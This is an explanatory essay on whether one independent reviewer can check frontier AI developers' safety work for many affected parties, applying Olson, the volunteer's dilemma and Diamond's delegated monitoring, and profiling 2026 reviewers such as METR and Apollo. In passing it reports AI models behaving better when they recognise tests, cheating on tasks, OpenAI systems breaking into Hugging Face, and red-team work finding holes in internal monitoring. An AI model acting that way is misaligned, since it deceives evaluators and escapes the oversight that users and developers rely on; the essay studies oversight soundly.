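# When one independent reviewer can check AI safety work for many affected parties

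## Who depends on AI safety work, and who could check it for them?

In an independent review of AI safety work, an outside body checks what AI companies do to keep their systems from causing harm. The companies that build the models, known as developers, do most of the safety work themselves and mostly out of public view. Many others depend on that work: customers, investors, insurers, governments, rival developers, and members of the public who may never have used a chatbot. Very few of them can check it. During 2026 a small group of outside organisations gained inside access to some of the largest developers, so whether one reviewer could check the work for everyone else has become a practical question.

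### What the work is, and why outsiders see so little of it

Some safety work concerns the model itself. Staff test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, train it to refuse such requests, and build classifiers, which are programs that screen for harmful output. Other work concerns the controls around the model: who may use an unreleased version, whether the logs record what it does, and how well the company protects the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, from theft. The rest is closer to office procedure, such as a rule about who can hold back a release or a way for engineers to get their concerns to the board.

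All of this is expensive, and so is checking it. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, rate the cost of auditing each layer as high, medium or low, based on judgement rather than measurement. They rate the model as the most expensive layer because auditing it takes scarce specialists and dedicated test infrastructure, and because new model designs and new ways around safeguards soon make old results out of date. Governance procedures are the cheapest to audit, and they change least. The shortage of specialists also limits how much can be checked. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation nonprofit METR, writes that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on fine details of how they trained a model, so METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for the developers and compete with them on pay.

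Even the amount of effort AI companies put into safety is hard to establish from outside. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a columnist asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI for staffing figures. They declined, so the business intelligence firm Glass.ai made its own count from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees. Three of the four companies called the estimate too low but again gave no figures. They may well be right, since a search of public profiles is imprecise, but outsiders can't check, and even an accurate headcount wouldn't measure the quality of the work.

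Publishing more would help only up to a point. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that published results rarely give the exact conditions of a test or show whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. Some of this secrecy has good reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that certain details would be useful to malicious actors and that others, such as how much computing power the company uses, are commercially sensitive.

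Buying access to the finished product and testing it is not enough either. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of the OpenAI systems that broke into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. The incident happened well before outsiders usually get to test a model, so in Apollo's view no test of the final version could have caught it. Apollo performs and sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in wider access, but its point about timing does not depend on its motives.

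### Principals, agents and hidden effort

Economists have terms for this situation, which a block of flats can illustrate. Forty households own the flats, and a contractor maintains the fire alarm. The households are the *principals*, the people who depend on the job, and the contractor is the *agent*, who does it. He can test every detector, or he can sign the inspection sheet without testing any. The households see the same signature either way, so his effort is *hidden effort*. Because fires are rare, the households learn almost nothing from a year without one about whether he does the tests.

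Suppose one household pays an engineer to spend an afternoon testing the system. If the engineer finds dead detectors and the contractor replaces them, all forty households are safer, including the thirty-nine that paid nothing. The household that paid can't exclude the others from the benefit, and sharing it doesn't make that household any less safe. A good with those two properties is a *public good*. Every household therefore has a reason to *free-ride*, which means waiting for somebody else to pay.

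An AI developer fits the contractor's role imperfectly because, unlike the households, most of the people who depend on its safety work never hired it and cannot dismiss it. Here, a principal is any party that depends on the work and on whose behalf someone might check it. The developer's interests overlap with those of its principals because it also suffers, through lawsuits or lost customers, when its model goes badly wrong. Their interests diverge when the harm falls mainly on people other than the developer, or when a rival is about to release first.

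### What each party has at stake

Users want a system that gives sound answers, keeps their data private and does not make them emotionally dependent on it, which Brundage and colleagues list among the risks an audit should cover. Business customers each have more to lose. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model inherits that model's faults, and a court may later find the firm negligent for choosing it, because the law has not settled what counts as reasonable care with AI. Investors could lose their capital. Insurers need data to set premiums, and some have excluded harm from AI altogether because they lack it.

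Brundage and colleagues give two reasons why AI developers should care about safety problems at rival companies. A bad accident at one company can set back a whole industry, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. And where buyers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, the careless ones can make the same claims at lower cost, which puts careful developers at a disadvantage.

Donors who pay for safety research need to know what developers already do well, or their money goes to problems that someone has solved. Governments are responsible for public safety, and they also buy AI systems. The public includes everyone who would suffer from a large-scale cyberattack or an engineered disease, whether or not they used the model involved. Members of the public have no contract with the developer that would let them ask questions.

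Most of these parties are *dispersed principals*, meaning that there are many of them and each has too little at stake to justify paying for a proper check alone. A large government is the most likely exception, and a very large investor or customer might be another.

The parties who depend on AI safety work also have different questions. An insurer wants to know the likely size of next year's claims, while a citizen may care most about a catastrophe so large that no insurer would be left to pay. A reviewer could answer the insurer thoroughly and tell the citizen almost nothing. For much the same reason, Brundage and colleagues doubt that one kind of audit can serve every purpose.

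### Kinds of review

*Internal audit* is a company's own check on itself. The auditors, who may be employees or a hired firm, report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they examine. Gomez and colleagues describe it as standard among listed companies and date it back to the 1930s. Its advantage is that the auditors are supposed to see everything. But they write for the board, so customers and citizens learn only what the company chooses to pass on.

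*Evaluation of a model* means putting questions or staged situations to an AI system and analysing what it does. Outside reviewers have mostly done this kind of work so far. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says it is very hard to make the results informative beyond the settings tested. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave better during them. Mallen still thinks the findings can be quite meaningful, and he cites fairly strong evidence that current systems that cheat on a task are not doing so to pursue a long-term goal.

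An *audit of a company's practices* covers the organisation as well as its product. In the definition Brundage and colleagues use, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. This includes verification, which means confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. A model that the company never releases can still do harm, and only this wider kind of review would look at how the company controls it.

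In *government inspection*, a public body acts as the reviewer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Unlike factory inspectors, who can insist on entry, these bodies have relied on developers' consent. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and they prefer private auditors under public supervision. Hiring is a real difficulty, but several of their co-authors work for organisations that would do the private auditing, including METR and Apollo Research, so their preference deserves somewhat less weight.

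### What "neutral" requires

A single reviewer checking on behalf of everybody must be neutral, which takes more than being an outsider. A neutral reviewer has no stake in the verdict, does not depend on the party under review, and owes no loyalty to one principal over the others.

A reviewer who owns shares in the developer has an obvious stake in the verdict, and Anthropic rules out such ownership for its evaluators. A reviewer that competes with the developer also has a stake. OpenAI and Anthropic have usefully assessed each other's systems, but neither could serve as the other's neutral reviewer. A stake can also bias a reviewer towards alarm. A nonprofit whose donors give because they fear AI may find it easier to raise money after a frightening report.

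It is hard for reviewers to be fully independent of the AI companies they review. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator (a reviewer whose staff work inside the company), also runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models, and it has acknowledged that this and its access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. Apollo Research, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in established industries.

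The loyalty requirement gets less attention than it should. An insurer's assessor might be wholly independent of the developer and still look only for faults that lead to insurance claims. A government institute answers to one government, whose interest in national security or domestic industry may not match what foreign users need to know.

No existing reviewer fully meets all of this, and perhaps none can in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant with a background in the nuclear industry, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the people under review. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with staff from some developers, and that some of its people have close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Disclosure lets readers decide how much to discount a reviewer's findings, but it does not make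 the reviewer neutral.

### The reviewers of 2026

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. Apollo Research looks for models that try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to put six of its staff inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce calls itself a nonprofit research lab and, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. AISI does its testing as part of the British state. Among commercial firms, Accenture works through Faculty, its specialist AI business, while Vals AI builds tests of how models perform on industry-specific tasks. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the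 spotlight* (2026) reports that Vals AI grew from eight employees to roughly thirty within the year.

METR's history shows how new the role is. It began as a team within another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and in March 2023 it published an account of early tests on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Some people took this for an audit, but METR later said that it had audited neither model and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight. It had worked under a confidentiality agreement and had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that the results would affect a decision about release. The testers never had the final version of GPT-4, and they could not retrain the versions they had. Retraining might have brought out abilities that prompting missed.

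Most of those limits have since loosened. In October 2025 METR published a review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first real audits, at the lowest of the four levels of assurance they propose. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *Updates* reports that one of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. It also records a similar exercise at OpenAI.

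METR also concluded publicly, in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. The reviewers objected in particular to the report's reliance on a staff survey that they thought gave little information about the overall level of risk. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access like an employee's.

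CNBC reports that METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR still has fewer than fifty full-time staff, and as of the end of September 2026, no law required developers to give them access.

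## Why do many affected parties leave the work unchecked?

Customers, insurers, governments and the public would all benefit if somebody checked AI safety work properly, but each has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay for the check, like the households in the block of flats. Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that a group can fail to get something that every member wants, even when every member acts sensibly.

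### A review worth $10 million that nobody buys

Suppose a thousand parties depend on one developer's safety work. A thorough review would cost $2 million, and each party would gain $10,000 from it because the developer would fix the faults it revealed. Together they would gain $10 million, five times the cost. But a party that bought the review alone would pay $2 million for a $10,000 benefit, so nobody buys it.

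If the parties split the bill equally, each would pay $2,000 and come out $8,000 ahead. But each of the 1,000 parties can see that it would do better still by keeping its $2,000. The reviewer would then have $1,998,000 instead of $2 million and would do almost exactly the same job, so the party that held back would get almost the whole benefit without paying.

Olson put the condition for a purchase into a short formula. Let *V* be the gain to the whole group, *C* the cost, and *F* the fraction of the group's gain that goes to one member. That member will buy alone only if its own gain, *F* × *V*, is larger than *C*, which is the same as saying that

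*F* > *C*/*V*.

Here *C*/*V* is 20%, and each party's share of the gain is 0.1%. A party's share would have to be 200 times larger for buying the review to make sense.

Olson argues that in a large group nobody notices one missing contribution, so a party need not contribute just to keep others from dropping out. He compares the group to a market with many small sellers. They would all earn more if they all produced less and the price rose, but none of them cuts production because one seller's cut would not move the price. He also notes that no major state in modern history has managed to live on voluntary contributions, even though governments can appeal to patriotism and provide the law and order that business depends on.

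Small groups are more likely to get shared work done. Olson calls a group *privileged* if at least one member would gain even by paying the whole cost itself. In an *intermediate* group, no member would do that, but there are few enough members for each to notice what the others do, so the work may or may not get done. A *latent* group, such as the thousand parties, is so large that one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone. Olson quotes the philosopher David Hume, who observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, since each knows that the project fails if he doesn't do his part. Hume added that a thousand people would struggle even to agree on a plan, and each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. Large groups also have to spend more on finding their members, bargaining with them and running an office, much of it before any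 reviewing begins.

A latent group can still act if its members face what Olson calls *selective incentives*, which are rewards only for contributors or penalties only for non-contributors. For example, a reviewer might give a detailed report only to subscribers. That could attract business customers choosing between models, but it would do little to attract ordinary citizens, who mainly want the developer to fix the faults and will benefit from the repairs whether or not they subscribe.

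Olson's theory is about people pursuing their own interests, and he says it is not especially useful for studying charities. Donations pay for much of the outside reviewing that exists, including METR's. So the theory gives good reason to expect less checking than the affected parties would choose if they could decide together, but not to expect none.

### When one party could afford the check

Some checks are much cheaper than a full review. Closely reading a developer's published safety report, or running a standard set of tests on a released model, may cost less than a single party stands to gain from it. Diekmann analysed this kind of situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). One volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, but each party would prefer that someone else volunteer, and if nobody does, they all lose.

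Suppose *n* parties decide separately whether to do a check. The check is worth *b* to each party and costs *c* to do, where *c* is less than *b*. A party that does the check gets *b* − *c* for certain. A party that does not gets *b* if at least one other party does the check and nothing otherwise, so each party's best choice depends on what the others do.

Things go well if everyone knows that one particular party will do the check. When the parties have no way to settle who that is, they are all in the same position, and game theorists look for a *symmetric mixed equilibrium*. Each party does the check with the same probability, and that probability is such that no party could do better by changing its own behaviour. Write *q* for the probability that a given party does not check. The chance that all of the other *n* − 1 parties fail to check is then *q*^(*n*−1). A party will leave its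 choice to chance only if both options are worth the same to it on average, so

*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)).

Rearranging gives *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*, and so *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)). The chance that nobody at all does the check is *q*^*n*, or

(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

If the check costs $4,000 and is worth $10,000 to each party, *c*/*b* is 0.4, with these results:

| Number of parties | Chance that a given party checks | Chance that nobody checks | Chance that two or more check |
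|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 16% | 36% |
| 10 | about 10% | about 36% | about 25% |
| 1,000 | about 0.09% | about 40% | about 23% |

More potential checkers make it more likely that nobody checks. Each party becomes less likely to check as the group grows, and this more than cancels the effect of having more parties who might do it. In equilibrium, checking and not checking have the same expected payoff, *b* − *c*, or $6,000, so a party among 999 others does no better on average than if it were alone and did the check itself.

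Archetti (2009), in *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*, applies the same mathematics to animals that spot a predator and must decide whether to risk giving the alarm. Animals can solve the problem by coordinating. Florida scrub jays take turns as lookouts with little overlap, so the flock is rarely unguarded and two birds seldom keep watch at once. Differences between individuals can also determine who acts, since the one that would lose least by volunteering will tend to volunteer first. Among the parties that depend on AI safety work, that would probably be an organisation that already employs people who know how to test models.

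The prediction that larger groups fail more often has not held up well in the laboratory. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had people play the game in groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but larger groups ended up without a volunteer less often. Goeree and colleagues can explain this by assuming that people's choices are partly random. Even a little randomness matters a lot in a large group. If each of 1,000 parties had just a 1% chance of doing the check for reasons of its own, the chance that nobody did it would be less than one in 20,000.

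Inexpensive checks will probably get done, since somebody is likely to read the published safety report out of curiosity or professional interest. But nobody will pay for the $2 million review on those grounds, and a party with only $10,000 at stake has no other reason to pay for it.

### Duplicated effort and conflicting aims

Free-riding leads to too little checking, but parties interested in the same developer can also waste money by checking the same thing. The last column of the table shows this happening even when everyone is trying to avoid paying. Large business customers could easily do this, since each might send the developer its own security questionnaire and pay its own staff to read the answers. Sharing the results would save most of that money, but it would also make free-riding more attractive, because a customer that expects to receive someone else's results has less reason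 to pay for its own.

Conflicting aims would remain a problem even if everyone were willing to pay. Suppose that half of the thousand parties worry about data leaks and half about biological weapons, and that a thorough review of either risk costs $2 million. Each review would be worth $5 million to the parties who want it, so both are worth buying. The parties still have to agree on which comes first and who pays for what, and each side has a reason to exaggerate how urgent its own concern is. The developer may benefit from this disagreement, because it can cooperate with whichever side asks for the least.

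A joint body can have the same trouble internally. The economist Jean Tirole described this in *Financial Regulation* when the European Union was setting up a common bank supervisor. He feared that national authorities would withhold information from the new supervisor just when it needed to intervene. He also thought that boards made up mainly of national representatives were bad at difficult decisions, citing the council of EU finance ministers before the euro crisis. He proposed giving the key supervisors in each country a European mission and status. A reviewer whose board had one seat for insurers, one for customers and one for each government would risk similar deadlock.

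Hiring one reviewer for everybody avoids duplicated work but not free-riding, because somebody still has to pay the reviewer and each party would again prefer that somebody else did. Each party may also leave it to others to punish a developer that ignores the findings, if doing so would burden whoever does it.

### One party large enough to pay

Shareholders in a large company face the problem of the thousand parties. Someone who owns a tiny fraction of the shares and fights to remove incompetent managers bears the cost of the fight, while the other owners collect nearly all of the gain. *Large Shareholders and Corporate Control* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1986) presents a model in which having one shareholder with a large minority of the shares partly solves this problem.

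A simple calculation shows why this could help, but only partly. Suppose closer oversight of the managers would raise a company's value by $10 million. An investor who owns 20% of the company gains $2 million and will pay for the oversight if it costs less than that. The small shareholders contribute nothing and share in the gain. Olson calls this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, though he means no moral judgement by it. The large investor also buys less oversight than would be best for the shareholders as a group. Because the investor receives a fifth of any gain, an extra dollar of oversight is worth paying for only if it adds at least $5 to the company's value. The group would want the oversight to continue until an extra dollar added only $1.

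*Blockholders* (Edmans and Holderness, 2018), a survey of research on large shareholders, describes them as critical in addressing free-rider problems. It is less clear that they do this mainly through patient monitoring. Zeckhauser and Pound found that other shareholders gained most when a large shareholder seemed to be trying to take control of the company. Similarly, Olson wrote in 1965 that most attempts to overthrow a company's management came from people who wanted to run it themselves. This weakens the comparison with AI, because few of the parties who want safety work checked could credibly threaten to take over the developer.

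Governments are the closest equivalent to a large shareholder. A large country could easily gain more than $2 million from even a small reduction in the chance of a serious cyberattack, so it can make sense for it to pay for a review alone. Britain and the United States already run testing institutes, which fits this reasoning. But a government mainly counts harm to its own citizens, and an AI accident could hurt people everywhere, so even a conscientious government is likely to buy less checking than people worldwide would want. Once one government has an institute, others have less reason to pay for their own. Governments also lack shareholders' power to vote managers out, and both institutes have depended on developers' consent to see anything.

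Insurers have a reason to pay for a review because they pay claims when things go wrong. That reason is much weaker for insurers that have excluded AI from their policies, and the rest need to investigate only the harm that leads to claims.

A very large customer may be able to insist on answers before signing a contract. It also has cheaper ways to protect itself, such as switching suppliers or putting its own filters around the model. These may protect the customer well, but they don't protect people exposed to the same model through another company's product.

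That leaves investors. Someone with a large stake in an AI developer can question its managers and perhaps replace them, as in Shleifer and Vishny's model. But an investor can lose no more than the amount invested, however much damage the developer does to others, and shares in the profit if a risky decision turns out well. Such an investor has good reason to look for faults that would drive customers away, but much less reason to look for faults that could lead to a disaster costing far more than the company could ever pay.

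So none of these parties has both a stake in all of the harm and the power to make a developer give outsiders access to its safety work. A large government has a greater stake and more power than the others.

### Supervisors who stand in for depositors

Banks have thousands of small depositors who cannot realistically examine them, so most countries have appointed a supervisor to do it. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole proposed the *representation hypothesis*, which holds that the state supervises banks on depositors' behalf because depositors lack the expertise, information and incentive to do it themselves.

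The hypothesis explains why, as Tirole points out, governments supervise even tiny banks whose failure would not endanger the financial system. It also explains why they place similar requirements on pension funds and insurance companies, which also hold the money of many small savers, and why they traditionally regulated investment banks without such savers lightly or not at all.

Their representative does more than inspect. Vives (1996) explains the model in a review of Dewatripont and Tirole's book. A bank manager's effort affects the quality of the bank's loans, but nobody can observe it. The manager cares only about keeping the perks of the job. Whoever controls the bank can let it carry on, which is risky, or stop and reorganise it, which is cautious. Shareholders lean towards carrying on because their losses are limited but their possible gains are not. Depositors lean towards stopping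 because they may lose their savings if a gamble fails and get none of the extra profit if it succeeds.

The best arrangement in the model leaves shareholders in charge while the bank is doing well and transfers control to the depositors' representative when it does badly. In practice, a minimum solvency requirement sets the point of transfer, and the supervisor steps in if the bank's own capital falls too low relative to its debts. A manager who knows this has a reason to take care beforehand. The representative could be private as well as public. In Douglas Diamond's model of banking, the bank itself plays a similar role by monitoring borrowers on behalf of its savers.

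Vives admires the theory but objects that it leaves out what many consider the main purpose of bank regulation, which is to keep one failure from bringing down the whole system. Tirole accepts that the theory does not explain the rescue of the hedge fund LTCM in 1998, or the rescues of American investment banks and the parent company of the insurer AIG in the later financial crisis, because these institutions did not serve small depositors. He still sees a connection, because a large failure among unsupervised firms can spread losses to the banks and insurers that hold ordinary people's savings.

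He also objects that extending supervision to every firm that might matter would be very difficult in practice. Supervisors were too scarce to oversee even the retail banks properly, and risky business tends to move to firms that nobody supervises. It would not have been easy to identify AIG or LTCM as dangerous in advance.

This argument applies to some parties affected by AI more than to others. Ordinary users and small business customers are much like depositors. They deal directly with the developer and rely on it but cannot realistically examine it, so the case for a representative applies to them almost unchanged. Someone who has never used an AI model but might catch a disease engineered with AI's help is more like a bystander in a financial crisis. That person also needs protection, but the representation hypothesis was not designed to explain why.

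Bank supervisors also have an accepted numerical measure for deciding when to intervene. There is no equally accepted measure of whether a developer's safety work has become inadequate, so a representative for AI users would have to rely much more on judgement. The users would have to trust that judgement, even though they are no better placed to monitor the representative than to monitor the developer.

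### Promising to pay if others do

A state can pay for a supervisor with taxes. Private parties who want to fund a shared reviewer voluntarily could try an *assurance contract*. Each party makes a binding promise to contribute, which takes effect only if enough others promise too. If the total falls short by the deadline, nobody pays. Crowdfunding sites often work this way. The contract removes one good reason not to contribute, the fear of giving money to a project that then collapses.

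Making pledges conditional on enough others joining does not remove the temptation to free-ride. Suppose an organiser asks each of the thousand parties to pledge $4,000, and the review goes ahead only if at least 500 agree. If exactly 499 others have pledged, a party that pledges pays $4,000 and gets a review worth $10,000 to it. If fewer have pledged, its pledge achieves nothing and it pays nothing. But if 500 or more have already pledged, the review will happen anyway, so a party that pledges wastes its $4,000.

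A party deciding whether to pledge therefore needs to know how likely its pledge is to be decisive. Suppose it thinks each of the others is as likely to pledge as not. The chance that exactly 499 of them pledge is about 2.5%, so the expected benefit of its own pledge is about $250. The chance that it will have to pay is a little over half, so the expected cost is about $2,100. A party that cares only about its own gain will not pledge.

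The organiser could instead require all thousand parties to pledge $2,000 each. No party could then get the review for free, because a single refusal would stop it. But Olson warned that anyone whose agreement is essential can demand a special payment for it, and that if several parties try this, the deal will probably fail. Ordinary carelessness might also stop the review. If each party had a 99.9% chance of signing in time, the chance of getting all thousand signatures would be only about 37%.

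In a variant called the *dominant assurance contract*, an entrepreneur pays a bonus to everyone who pledged if the project fails to reach its target, and makes a profit if it succeeds. If every pledge is essential and the parties cannot bargain for special terms, each party does better by signing, whatever the others do. But somebody has to take on the entrepreneur's risk. With a bonus of $100, a single missing signature would cost the entrepreneur $99,900. Lowering the target would reduce that risk but let some parties benefit without paying.

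Assurance contracts are more likely to work when the parties are few and large. Ten big customers that each stood to gain $1 million from the same $2 million review could agree to pay $200,000 each. They could negotiate directly, and everyone would notice if one tried to back out. They would probably also choose a review of the risks that matter to big customers.

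## When does one reviewer cost less than many monitors?

Ten large customers who share the cost of a reviewer can't see how hard the reviewer works, just as they can't see how hard the developer works. If each of them has to watch the reviewer, they may save nothing by hiring one. Diamond (1984), in *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring*, worked out when delegating the checking is still worthwhile. He studied banks, which check borrowers so that depositors don't have to. Diamond (1996), in *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring*, worked through a simpler version of the argument with numbers.

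### Ten thousand lenders and one borrower

In Diamond's example, a business needs $1 million, and 10,000 people have $100 each to lend. The project has an 80% chance of bringing in $1.4 million and a 20% chance of bringing in $1 million. Everyone knows these odds, but only the borrower will see the result, and he can keep any money he doesn't report. The lenders want an average return of 5%, so together they need to get back $1,050,000 on average.

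The lenders need a threat, because if they asked for a share of the profits, the borrower would report none. Without checking, their best option is an ordinary debt. The borrower promises a fixed sum, and the lenders close the business if he pays less. Diamond assumes that closure leaves nothing for anybody, though the argument also works if the lenders recover a little.

The fixed sum has to be more than $1 million for the lenders to average 5%. When the project brings in only $1 million, even an honest borrower can't pay, and the lenders close him down. They get their money 80% of the time, so the promised sum has to be $1,312,500. The other 20% of the time, they destroy a business that has $1 million in it, an average loss of $200,000.

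A lender who checked the business could tell bad luck from a lie and accept $1 million when that was all the business had. Checking would therefore save $200,000 on average, and it costs only $200. A single rich lender would do it. But if 10,000 small lenders each checked, they would spend $2 million in total, and each would pay $200 to protect a $100 loan.

Having one banker check a borrower for all the lenders is meant to deal with one conflict of interest, but it introduces another, because the banker can also mislead the lenders. Diamond's Nobel lecture, *Financial Intermediaries and Financial Crises* (2022), gives the example of a borrower who puts the money into a shady deal with his brother-in-law. The banker can see the deal but the lenders can't, and nothing stops the three men from agreeing to tell the lenders that there was only $1 million.

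### When delegation pays

Diamond compares three ways of dealing with the borrower. The lenders can do without checking and lose *S*, the amount that checking would have saved. All *m* of them can check, at a cost of *K* each. Or they can appoint one monitor, who also spends *K* on checking but brings a *delegation cost*, *D*, which covers whatever the lenders lose or spend because they have to secure the monitor's own effort and honesty. Appointing the monitor pays when

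*K* + *D* ≤ min(*S*, *m* × *K*),

where "min" means the smaller of the two amounts in brackets.

In the example, *K* is $200, *S* is $200,000 and *m* × *K* is $2 million. *S* is smaller than *m* × *K*, so a banker is worth having if *D* is no more than *S* − *K*, which is $199,800 per loan. Whether *D* is that low depends on how many loans the banker makes.

### Why one loan is not enough

Suppose a banker raises $1 million from 10,000 depositors and lends it all to one business. If the project brings in only $1 million, he can verify this, so he takes the $1 million and leaves the business open. But he has had to promise his depositors more than $1 million, for the same reason that the borrower did, and now he can't pay them in full. The depositors can't tell whether he was unlucky or is cheating them. Their only protection is to close the bank whenever it pays too little. They therefore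 close it 20% of the time, just as often as they would have closed the business, so the banker saves them nothing.

Now suppose the bank raises $2 million from 20,000 depositors and lends it to two businesses whose fortunes are unrelated. Both do badly only 4% of the time. When just one does badly, the extra money from the other can cover the shortfall, so the bank pays its depositors 96% of the time. To give them an average return of 5%, it has to promise them a total of $2,187,500, so if one borrower can pay only $1 million, the other has to pay at least $1,187,500.

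Diamond sets each borrower's payment slightly higher, at $1,188,750, to give the banker a reason to check. Checking benefits him only when exactly one borrower does badly, which happens 32% of the time. If both pay in full, checking makes no difference to him, and if both do badly, he loses the bank anyway. The higher payment leaves him $1,250 when exactly one does badly. This is worth $400 to him on average, which equals the cost of checking both borrowers.

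The borrowers now pay 18.875% interest instead of 31.25%, the depositors still earn 5% on average, and nobody has to watch the banker. He checks the borrowers because he keeps what is left after paying the depositors. He earns most of his income when both loans go well, and that income totals far more than $400. Diamond calls the excess a *control rent*. Competition between two-loan banks can't remove it, because a banker with less at stake would stop checking.

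With more loans, *D* falls. If a bank lends to very many unrelated businesses, the share that do badly hardly varies, the bank almost never fails, and the control rent shrinks towards nothing. Borrowers would then pay about 5.02% on average, of which 0.02% covers the $200 check. Diamond showed that spreading loans helps here even if nobody dislikes risk, which is the usual reason to diversify. It helps because bad luck averages out in a large enough pool, so a banker who pays too little can no longer blame bad luck.

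### A slip in the published figure

Diamond's 1996 article gives *D* as $140,800 per loan, which is $80,000 for bank failure plus $60,800 of control rent. The $80,000 appears to be a mistake. It is 4% of the $2 million lost when the bank fails, so it covers both loans, while the control rent covers only one. The failure cost for a single loan is $40,000, which makes *D* $100,800.

Adding up where the money goes confirms this. A project brings in $1,320,000 on average, and the shares have to come to that total:

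| Average amount per project | Debt without checking | Two-loan bank |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders or depositors | $1,050,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Borrower | $70,000 | $169,000 |
| Banker, including $200 for checking | none | $61,000 |
| Lost through closures | $200,000 | $40,000 |

If closures cost $80,000 per loan, the right-hand column would total $40,000 more than the project earns. Diamond's conclusion holds either way, because *K* + *D* is $101,000 with the corrected figure and $141,000 with the published one, both well below the $200,000 saved.

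About 60% of the corrected *D* is profit for the banker, which is a cost to the people he serves but isn't wasted. A well-paid reviewer of AI safety work might likewise look expensive because much of the fee is profit.

### A thousand parties and a margin of $8 million

In the earlier example, each of a thousand parties would gain $10,000 from a $2 million review of one developer, so *K* is $2 million and *S* is $10 million. If every party insisted on its own review, *m* × *K* would be $2 billion. *S* is smaller than *m* × *K*, so a shared reviewer is worth having as long as *D* is no more than *S* − *K*, or $8 million.

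That is four times the cost of the review, but *D* includes several kinds of loss. Suppose the parties pay the reviewer $500,000 more than its costs so that it has something to lose, and spend another $300,000 on a second opinion. Suppose the reviewer also misses faults worth 30% of the possible benefit, or $3 million, because it wants to avoid conflict. Then *D* is $3.8 million and the parties still gain $4.2 million. Even a reviewer who delivered only a fifth of the benefit would cover its $2 million cost if it had no other failings. The margin disappears faster if people rely on a false assurance and drop their own precautions.

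With only a few principals, *m* × *K* sets the limit on *D* instead. If the whole $10 million of benefit went to two governments that would each otherwise pay for a review, sharing a reviewer would save them one review, so *D* could be at most $2 million. The limit would be $4 million for three governments and $8 million for five. Adding more governments would not raise it further unless they would also benefit from the review.

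For AI developers, *m* × *K* understates the cost of separate checks. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that a review from inside the company takes up the developer's staff time as well as the reviewer's, and may slow or displace other work. Outsiders working on site are also likely to see trade secrets, sometimes by accident. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting and supervising these outsiders, limiting what they can take away, and making them wait before they join a competitor. A company could take these precautions with one team, but it could hardly repeat them for a thousand.

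If each party ran its own review, the parties would also compete for the same scarce specialists, which would raise *K* for everyone. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite having raised the money.

Diamond's inequality doesn't account for who pays. His bank has no free-rider problem because savers earn interest only if they deposit money. But affected parties can benefit from a shared safety review without paying for it, so a reviewer can cost millions of dollars less than separate monitors and still not find anyone to hire it.

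### What the banker has and the safety reviewer lacks

A banker who checks carelessly loses his own money, but a reviewer of AI safety work has no comparable stake, because a safer model benefits the people who would otherwise have been harmed. METR takes no payment from AI companies. A commercial reviewer gets a fee, but it is usually the same however hard the reviewer works, and some ways of paying reviewers would make them less honest.

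An insurer that did its own reviews would come closest to the banker's position, because it keeps the premiums it doesn't pay out in claims. But it would have a stake only in the harm it insures.

The more serious difference is in what outsiders can see. Diamond's depositors don't know whether the banker checked anything, but they know how much he paid them. That is enough to make the arrangement work, because they can close the bank if he pays too little. People who rely on a safety reviewer have no such measure. If the reviewer reports no serious fault and the year passes without an accident, they still can't tell whether the reviewer checked anything, just as the forty households couldn't tell from the signed fire-alarm sheet.

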